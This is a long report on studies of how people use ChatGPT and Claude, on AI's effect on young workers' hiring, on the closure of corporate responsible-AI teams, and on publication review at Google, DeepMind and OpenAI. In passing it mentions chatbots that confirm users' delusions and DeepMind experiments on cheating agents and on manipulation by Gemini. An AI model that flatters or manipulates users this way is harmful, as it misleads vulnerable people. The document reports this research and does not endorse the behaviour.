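OpenAI's closest equivalent to the Index is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They had a language model classify a sample of more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% of the total. About 40% of work messages were for writing, the most common use at work. Only about 4% of all messages were about programming.

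The gap between 4% for programming on ChatGPT and 37% for computing on Claude is partly due to what each study counted. Handa and colleagues tried to exclude conversations unrelated to any occupation's tasks, whereas the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages. Even if every programming message on ChatGPT was for work, programming would make up only about 15% of its work use. That is still less than half of Claude's share, so most of the remaining gap is probably because Claude attracted programmers early, while ChatGPT attracted a much broader group.

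Neither study shows how a typical company uses AI, because both excluded business accounts. A reader might conclude from the ChatGPT figures alone that AI mostly helps office workers write, or from the Claude figures alone that it mostly affects programmers.

### Could a model do a day's work?

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that adoption and growth figures lag behind the technology, so they tested directly whether models could already do professional work.

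The researchers chose nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. From these, they picked 44 occupations that are mostly done on a computer and have the highest total earnings in their sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often some files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or set of slides. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

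For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same field compared the expert's work with a model's without being told which was which. The best model in the results OpenAI published was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the professionals rated as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. It was especially good at layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

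The time saved by a model that scores near 50% depends on how long its work takes to check, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do half of anyone's job. If an expert spends an hour checking the model's work on a seven-hour task, and has to redo the task from scratch half the time, the average time is one hour plus half of seven, or 4.5 hours, which saves about 36%. If checking took 3.5 hours, the model would save no time.

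The tasks also left out much of what makes a job difficult. The models got complete instructions and one attempt, with no colleagues to consult and no need to work out what the client really wanted. Their performance fell when the researchers gave them less context. But the models in the study date from 2025, and OpenAI's had been improving steadily, so newer ones would probably do better.

Professional judgement is also an imprecise measure. Two experts who compared the same pair of work products agreed only 71% of the time. Some experts could also have guessed which product came from a model. For example, Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, occasionally included its own name in its work.

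### What usage data leave out

Usage data are good evidence of where people use AI. They show heavy use in programming and writing and very little in construction, and they can reveal new uses early. By February 2026, for example, automated sales outreach's share of API traffic had at least doubled in three months.

But usage data can't show whether a company hired fewer programmers, paid them more, or sold more software. The Index's "average task value," which fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour on Claude.ai between November and February, measures what American workers earn for doing similar tasks, not what Claude's work was worth.

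To fill some of these gaps, Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60%. People who gave Claude the most work were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

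The survey evidence is encouraging but weak. Everyone in the survey used Claude regularly, about 30% worked in computing, and only 12% were women. People who had already lost work to AI may also have had less reason to keep using Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that people who feel they are learning may still be losing skills.

### The 19% gap

The best evidence on hiring comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment at the firms in their sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

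Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. For every 100 of them working in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. The equivalent figure for the less exposed occupations was about 110. The economists therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay hasn't adjusted in the same way.

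On the new, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in about a year. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but these are not directly comparable because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) publishes monthly updates.

This study is only partly independent of the labs, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations mainly by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and used the Economic Index to separate automation from augmentation. A review by Brookings, an American think tank, describes several prominent studies that combine exposure or usage measures with employment data in this way. Random errors in the scores would tend to hide a gap rather than create one. The bigger danger is that the scores also reflect some other feature of an occupation,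 such as how many of its workers have degrees.

The study gives the labs' measures some outside support. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude for automation, and it was flat or rising where they used it for augmentation. We would have little reason to expect this pattern if the Index's distinction were meaningless. However, the main result relies on Claude.ai conversations from the Index's early days, when it had no business data.

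### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI is the cause. Other economists have offered different explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which could reduce hiring in industries such as technology, where many jobs are also exposed to AI. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the argument is reasonable.

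The payroll data are evidence that interest rates don't explain the whole gap. The gap remains when the economists account for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. And it isn't obvious why interest rates would hurt young people most in the jobs where Claude automates tasks.

A more serious problem is that the gap shrinks when the economists adjust for how much education each occupation requires, and they can't tell from the payroll data why. Companies may have cut back on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many earlier. But AI might also affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the economists want to measure.

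Timing is another difficulty, because more and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and UK, beginning in 2022. That supports the pattern but not necessarily AI as its cause, because few companies can have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT in the one month of 2022 that followed its release.

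The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so the gap may be a different size in the country as a whole.

A March 2026 study by Anthropic's economists, summarised by Digital Applied (2026), found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed workers and others. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of finding a job in an exposed occupation was 14% lower, which the researchers called only marginally significant. These findings are weaker than the Stanford study's, but they agree on the direction of the effect and who is affected. AI probably explains part of the decline in young people's hiring, but nobody has shown how much.

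### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who use AI far more than most workers do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative, and junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

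Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* adds that, in the study, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, while deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times. Code changes are a poor measure of output, since an engineer can make five times as many without the product becoming five times as good. Sales are closer to what a company wants, but Anthropic's products were in great demand, so AI agents may not have caused the extra deals.

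The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Technical hiring was still growing, so Anthropic may not have hired fewer juniors. If total technical hiring had tripled, the number of juniors hired would be unchanged. But about a third of the machine-learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI, so growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A company that builds AI and is growing fast may be a poor guide to other employers. Anthropic's later study *Working with AI* looked at 58 American businesses that use its products. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two said AI had eliminated a role and put someone out of work. Ten had hired more people because of AI, but about two-thirds had hired fewer than they would have without it. That fits the payroll data, in which the gap also comes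 mainly from reduced hiring. However, the businesses could only estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than to represent American employers.

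## How long have the teams that do this work lasted?

Studies that follow jobs or chatbot use over time only work if a company keeps paying the people who run them. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch closed or broke up five responsible-AI teams, which worked on the fairness, ethics or social harms of AI products. These closures are a reason to doubt that the labs' own teams will last, but the five teams did different work and ended in different ways.

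| Team | Known size | Its task | What the company did | Reason and what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | 20 to 24 | Look for potential harm to society in new products | Disbanded the team in September 2022 and expected most members to move elsewhere in Meta | Preferred separate teams for specific issues |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Unclear | Study bias in Twitter's own algorithms | Laid off all but one member in November 2022 | Company-wide cuts under a new owner |
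| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | Help designers apply the company's AI principles | Transferred most members in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023 | Gave product teams the responsibility and kept the Office of Responsible AI |
| Twitch, AI ethics | Unclear | Reduce bias in AI products | Cut the team in March 2023 | Gave product teams the responsibility |
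| Meta, Responsible AI | Unclear | Reduce bias and other harm from Meta's AI | Laid off some members earlier in 2023 and reassigned the rest in November | Wanted more resources for generative AI |

All five teams closed, but not all of their members lost their jobs. Meta mostly reassigned people, while Microsoft reassigned some and laid off others. Twitter cut its team in a general layoff that removed about half the company's staff within days of Elon Musk's takeover, and Twitch cut its team during a layoff of about 400 people.

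### From 30 people to none

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives the fullest account of any of these closures, partly because its reporters obtained audio of a staff meeting. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and the Ethics and Society team helped designers work out what they meant for a product. The team's engineers, designers and philosophers made a role-playing game about the harm a product might do. By 2022 the team was working on the risks of adding OpenAI's models to Microsoft's software.

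In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider. He declined but said the team was evolving rather than going away. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that the team would be eliminated.

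If the team still had about 30 members that October, roughly three-quarters of them were transferred out and a quarter were laid off. So Microsoft did lay off its ethics team, but it lost fewer ethics specialists than that headline suggests. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people doing responsible-AI work over the previous six years, and Platformer counted three groups that still did some. Former employees thought the company had lost the people who connected the rules to product design, which a headcount wouldn't show.

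Meta ended its Responsible Innovation team only a year after one of the company's vice presidents had promoted it (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). A spokesperson said the company still shared the team's goals but thought issue-specific teams would pursue them better (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). Most members were supposed to do similar work elsewhere in Meta, though they weren't guaranteed jobs, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Dissolves the Team Designed to Protect Society from Facebook* (2022).

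Meta's Responsible AI team lasted longer, about four years from its start in 2019, according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes how Meta moved the team during that time from the central AI division to Social Impact, a department that makes tools for nonprofits. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reports that some members had already lost their jobs in 2023 before Meta split up the rest that November. Most of those remaining joined the generative AI team, which was then only nine months old. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work, but by then the team had been in at least three parts of the company, and moving that often makes it hard to build lasting relationships with product managers.

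### Which of these teams did research?

Twitter's team most resembled the societal-impact teams at today's labs. Its researchers helped with a 2021 study that found Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it covered. The study relied on a random group of users whom Twitter had kept on an unranked timeline. No university could have set up that comparison from outside, so closing the team put at risk research that nobody else could easily take over.

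The other cases are less similar. Meta's Responsible Innovation team mainly advised on products. Microsoft's team investigated products and wrote up its findings, mostly for colleagues. Meta's Responsible AI team did both fairness research and engineering, and Twitch's team seems to have worked on the company's own products. At most two of the five were research teams in the usual sense.

The record from 2022 and 2023 is therefore better evidence about teams that ask colleagues to change a product than about teams that publish studies. A research team can defend itself by citing its papers, which bring the company some credit and help it recruit. But the team may also be easier to cut when money is short, because no product depends on it. We can't tell from the five closures which of these matters more. We also can't tell how often such teams fail, because the five come from lists of teams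 that closed, and nobody reports that a team has survived another year.

### Why are they easy to cut?

Platformer writes that the work requires people to say "no" or "slow down" in companies that often don't want to hear it. A responsible-AI team usually can't stop a launch, so it has to persuade the product team. If it objects too often, people may stop inviting it to meetings.

For example, Microsoft's team found that anyone could use Bing Image Creator to imitate an artist's style by typing the artist's name and a medium such as painting. In a memo, the team warned that this could threaten artists' livelihoods and damage the company's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a handful of countries, but Microsoft said it did modify the tool in response to the team's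 concerns. Both accounts could be true, and in either case the team did not make the decision.

A team that does its job well can also create a legal risk that a less careful team wouldn't, because it puts its warnings in writing. If artists sue, their lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, and a memo in which the team predicted the problem is awkward evidence.

It's also hard for a team to show what it has prevented. Suppose it reviews 50 products in a year and delays ten of them by two weeks each. Managers can see 20 weeks of delay. If two of the ten products would otherwise have caused a scandal, nobody knows which two, because the scandals never happened. The cost of delay, however, can be concrete. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

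Interviews with people in these jobs suggest that Microsoft wasn't unusual. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers who were trying to build ethical principles into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and had trouble translating their goals into the metrics their companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on.

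Lab researchers who study users or groups of agents rely somewhat less on other teams' goodwill. Journalists and economists use Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, whether or not it changes anything at Anthropic. But when researchers find that a chatbot tends to confirm users' delusions, fixing it still depends on the goodwill of the people who train the chatbot.

### The argument for breaking them up

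Montgomery told his staff that Microsoft was putting more of the work into the teams that build its products. The argument has some merit, even though a company closing a central team has an obvious motive to make it. One former member of Ethics and Society recalled that product staff would read the company's principles and say they didn't know how the principles applied. That is a fairly good reason to give each product team a colleague who does know. Someone who sits with the designers can object to a feature in the first week, whereas a central reviewer may not see it until the team has worked on it for six months.

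However, a colleague who moves to a product team reports to a manager with a launch date to meet. A central team can also back up a member who raises an unpopular objection, while an ethicist alone among 40 engineers may prefer to keep quiet. The influence a person gains from the move probably depends on who decides their pay and promotion, and on whether someone senior outside the product team will listen when they disagree. Microsoft and Meta don't seem to have published anything showing whether their transferred staff changed more decisions than before. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether staff spread across product teams are still doing the work.

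The argument also fits some work better than other work. If thirty people are spread over ten products, each product gets three, which may be enough to test whether a health chatbot gives parents bad advice. But those three have little reason to study what happens when their company's shopping agent meets a competitor's pricing agent, because neither product's team is responsible for that problem. They also couldn't easily run something like the Economic Index, which needs the same measurements across products for years. Breaking up a team might therefore improve reviews of individual products, but it would probably end research on interactions between agents or on society as a whole.

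### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which included a group of economists, worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. In October 2024 its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the team. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the company reassigned the rest of the staff to other teams, which Brundage didn't name.

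The economists' work seems to have been reassigned rather than ended. OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Chatterji co-wrote, the following year, so the company kept doing economic research. It's much harder to tell what happened to the rest of the team's work, because it has no equivalent publication.

Brundage's job had been shrinking for some time. He once worked on methods for testing AI safety and on national and international policy, but by the end he dealt only with a possible superhuman AGI, while newer executives with government experience took over much of the policy work. Meyer notes that this often happens to early employees at fast-growing companies, and suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage also objected to limits on what he could publish, so the reorganisation was probably not his only reason for leaving.

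The team was one of several that OpenAI closed. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. In September 2024 it set up a small Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission among staff and the public, then reassigned the members in February 2026, when their leader became the company's "chief futurist". Neither team worked on societal impact in the sense used here, and Superalignment studied the single-model dangers that are supposed to crowd out societal research. OpenAI seems to reorganise its teams often, including those doing the safety work it has called most important. This would make a ten-year study hard to run there, but it also weakens the argument that the company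 treats societal research unusually badly.

### What has lasted?

Team names can be misleading because the same people may continue the same research under a new name, so authorship is a better guide. Joel Leibo co-wrote DeepMind's study of apples and wolves in 2017, led the development of Melting Pot in 2021, and co-wrote a critique of the Melting Pot contest in 2025. His work on cooperation between agents has therefore spanned eight years, twice as long as Meta's Responsible AI team existed. At Anthropic, McCain worked on Clio in 2024, on emotional conversations in 2025 and on users' judgement in 2026. The fact that two researchers stayed doesn't prove that their teams kept their size or budget, but these lines of research have at least continued.

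Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day. According to 9to5Google (2026), he still advises its new leaders and works with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on AGI strategy. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in its early days, now runs the lab. The Decoder reports that he oversees both research and the Gemini models and app, and answers directly to Pichai. He therefore has to weigh long-term research against the needs of a major product. This could hurt work on groups of agents, or it could help if Google wants to sell agents that work together. After two months, it is too early to tell, though the lab did publish its experiment with 100 agents in the second month.

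### Anthropic puts three teams together

In March 2026, Anthropic combined three of its teams into the Anthropic Institute, whereas other companies had mostly split teams up. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, including dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. In the institute's founding statement, Anthropic also mentions new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

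The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Ethics and Society had about the same number in 2020, at a much larger company. Most of the 30 already worked at Anthropic, so the launch was more a reorganisation than an expansion, although Anthropic announced three outside hires and said it was recruiting more. The institute's staff in the Frontier Red Team mostly don't study societal impact in the sense used here. The institute has no separate team for interactions between agents, which are one item on a long list of research questions.

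Combining the teams under Clark, a founder with a senior title, gives the researchers a better chance of being heard than a team much lower in the company would have. Clark also has a public role, so closing the institute would embarrass the company more than reassigning a few economists would. But a single institute might not survive the loss of its leader, as three separate teams could. If Clark left or fell out with his colleagues, all three teams could suffer at once.

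Anthropic kept its lobbying in a separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck. Although both groups work for Anthropic, this should make the institute's research a little easier to trust, because the people who measure AI's effect on jobs don't also have to persuade Congress of the company's position.

### What is the DeepMind Institute?

Google launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. It describes itself as a platform for publishing and discussing ideas about a world with AGI, and adds that its pieces "should not be read as Google's official view". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the managing editor. He directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, who leads research at Google (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute is closer to a magazine than to Anthropic's institute, and seems to have no research staff of its own.

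Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026) lists the future of work and the safe design and management of communities of AI agents among the DeepMind Institute's topics. Eight days after its launch, the institute had published eight pieces, including its own introduction. Two were about groups of agents. One covered cheats and whistleblowers, and the other, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), returns to the idea that AGI may emerge from a network of agents. Others were about economic policy and sharing the benefits of AI. At least one author, the Cambridge academic Stephen Cave, came from outside Google.

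Two of the eight essays are about multi-agent work, a much higher share than any count of the labs' papers has found, but eight is a tiny sample and an essay isn't an experiment. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) quotes the founders' introductory essay, in which they write that their authors won't always agree. That is healthy in a place for debate, but the disclaimer also means Google isn't committed to anything those authors write, so it can publish a good essay on the dangers of agent markets without changing anything it does.

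A platform like this is cheap to run, so Google has little reason to close it to save money. It could still become inactive if busy researchers stopped writing for it. We couldn't infer much from its survival about the researchers whose experiments it publicises, because they work in other parts of Google and depend on those departments for their jobs.

### Where the researchers have gone

Anthropic has hired from both of its main rivals. Matt Botvinick was a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, where he co-wrote the Habermas Machine study and another in which an AI system divided money in ways people would vote for. He joined the Anthropic Institute to lead its work on AI and the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and now connects Anthropic's economic research to the training of its models. The institute's third founding hire, Anton Korinek,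 is an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia.

People who research single models have moved the same way. Jan Leike, who had helped run OpenAI's Superalignment team, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both went to Anthropic in 2024. By August of that year, around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months, according to Meyer.

Others have moved between labs and independent work. Allan Dafoe was at Oxford when he helped write the agenda for cooperative AI and later joined Google DeepMind. Michiel Bakker went from working on the Habermas Machine to working on Habermolt, outside the labs. When Brundage left OpenAI, he planned to join or start a nonprofit because people dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from a company that sells it.

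A field can survive a lot of turnover because researchers take their methods and ideas with them, but they can't take the data. Hitzig knows how one might study ChatGPT's effects on its users, but she now works at Anthropic, where researchers can observe only Claude's. Someone who starts a long study at one lab and moves to another has to start again with different users, and the colleagues who stay may not want to continue the original study.

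If researchers keep moving to Anthropic, more of this research could end up there. That might help the research in the short run, because 30 people working together can probably do more than three groups of ten at rival firms. But a change of strategy at Anthropic could then stop most of it. The evidence for this drift is fairly thin, however, because companies announce the people they hire and rarely the people they lose, and Anthropic's founding statement for the institute mentions only arrivals.

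### What would protect a team?

More money would help, but a promise of it may not be kept. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, yet Fortune reported that the team's requests for much less had often failed. Clark has said he has "no concerns" about research funding, according to The Decoder. That is good to hear from someone in his position, but it doesn't guarantee the funding. A budget fixed for several years, with a rule about who can change it, would give more assurance. The amount should also be public, so that outsiders can object if it is cut.

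A team that reports to the top of the company has somebody who can defend it. Meta's Responsible AI team ended up in a department that made tools for charities, where it must have been hard to influence the company's main AI products. Clark's position is much stronger. The institute also drew up its research agenda with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic expects the institute's research to become an important source of information for the trustees. If they came to rely on it, they would have a reason to object to the institute's closure, but nobody has tested whether they would object or whether the company would listen.

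A legal duty makes a company do the work whether or not its leaders believe in it. The European Union, for instance, requires very large online platforms to carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they pose to society. A company with such a duty can shut down its responsible-AI team, but somebody still has to write the assessment. But the law protects only the task it describes, so a company might well keep the lawyers who fill in the forms and let go of the researchers who would have found something new. Even without such a law, Microsoft closed the team that worked out how to apply its rules and kept the office that wrote them.

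Outside funding protects researchers from changes in a company's strategy, but the funder's strategy may change too. The multi-agent grants from Google DeepMind and its partners last only one or two years, and most of the teams that were closed had lasted longer. Funding can also threaten researchers' independence, or appear to, which is why Brundage hesitated when OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his new work.

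Outside funding may be enough for experiments with agents, but research on users also needs the company's records. A company could agree in advance to give a university or public body access to a defined set of records for, say, ten years, with a penalty if it backed out. The measurements would then continue even if the company closed its own team. The company would lose some control over what people learn about its product, which is probably why companies have been more willing to announce institutes than to sign agreements like this.

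## Can researchers inside a lab publish findings the company dislikes?

A research team may have little say over what it publishes, even if it keeps its staff and budget. Most companies put papers through publication review, an internal process for approving, changing or blocking them before release. Some review is easy to defend, because papers can reveal trade secrets or users' private data. But people who worked at Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have complained that their employers also stopped unwelcome results from being published.

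### Google and the "stochastic parrots"

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. With several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They warned that the models take a lot of energy to train, that they learn prejudice from collections of text too big for anyone to check, and that people mistake fluent writing for understanding.

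That November, a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and what they had said, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also criticised the company's diversity efforts in an email to colleagues. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

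Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gaps in a literature review normally lead to a request for changes, so Dean's reasons don't fully explain why Google wanted its employees' names removed from it.

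"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" passed peer review and came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google had fired her in February, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders can't tell whether Google would have fired somebody else for the same breach.

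Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers working on a paper about content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft said such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation, while the published version said they could promote accurate information and fairness.

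Reuters couldn't establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review. In February 2021 it reported that Google's lawyers had wanted "concerns" changed to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in another paper. Edits like these are harder to notice than a blocked paper because the study still comes out. Google's research managers promised staff a clearer process that month.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

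In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises the report, the new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to get several approvals.

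Commercial secrecy explains much of this. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots, but the company was slow to profit from it. Secrecy doesn't explain every case, though. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If Gemini does worse in a comparison, competitors could learn most of that by running the same test themselves. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' models to avoid looking hostile, and quotes a scientist who called being unable to publish a "career killer".

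DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. According to Berkowitz, a blogger who summarised the report, the company also said that the rules helped researchers by making clear early on what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The point about early clarity is fair, because it can keep researchers from spending a year on a paper they can't publish, but the number of published papers doesn't address the complaint about the missing ones.

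In these summaries, none of the blocked papers is about groups of agents or effects on society. DeepMind has since published its experiments on cheating agents and on manipulation by Gemini, so the rules don't stop all unflattering work. The rules may matter less than the choice of what to study, since they only affect studies that researchers have time to start. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind has organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and that some researchers think this is displacing open-ended science.

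### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, the month the company published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which he co-wrote. Wired reported on his departure that December. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

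Four unnamed sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings that made AI look bad for the economy, and that at least two people had left the team over it. An outside economist who had worked with the company, also unnamed, told Wired that OpenAI increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. Some retellings use stronger language than Wired quoted. For example, Landymore writes in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Cunningham accused the team of becoming a propaganda arm.

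Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message shortly after Cunningham left. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it should also build solutions because it was "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI publicly denied suppressing anything. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

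OpenAI could have expanded the team and still become more cautious about what it published. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a political strategist known for damage control. Economists whose boss reports to the company's chief lobbyist can guess which results will be welcome, even without a written rule.

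In spring 2026, Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times, again citing unnamed sources, that Lehane had killed or sidelined several research projects. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, lists five subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between city and country, ChatGPT's influence on people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," while her sources said the company wouldn't release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

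Lehane's explanation fits the forecasts, which Saunders admits may have been premature, but not the gender gap, because studying who uses a product is highly applied research. OpenAI had also published on that gap before, and when it presented the 2025 study on its forum, it mentioned that the gap was shrinking. Nobody outside the company knows what the later work would have found. If OpenAI does wait for a solution before publishing, it will withhold findings longest on the problems that are hardest to solve.

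Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it closed. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that so many people at OpenAI reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and said he couldn't rank his reasons for leaving. Business Insider reports that he referred to a feeling among staff that speaking up "has big costs".

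Brundage's account could be true even if nobody set out to censor him, because six reviewers with one small objection each can stop a paper that none of them meant to block. But some of the pressure was more direct. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

### Anthropic's experiment with outsiders

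In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data with Clio, its tool for summarising conversations, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers.

| Group | Subject | Conversations studied | Share of conversations affected by redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How people work with Claude | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 4.28% |
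| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 2.96% |

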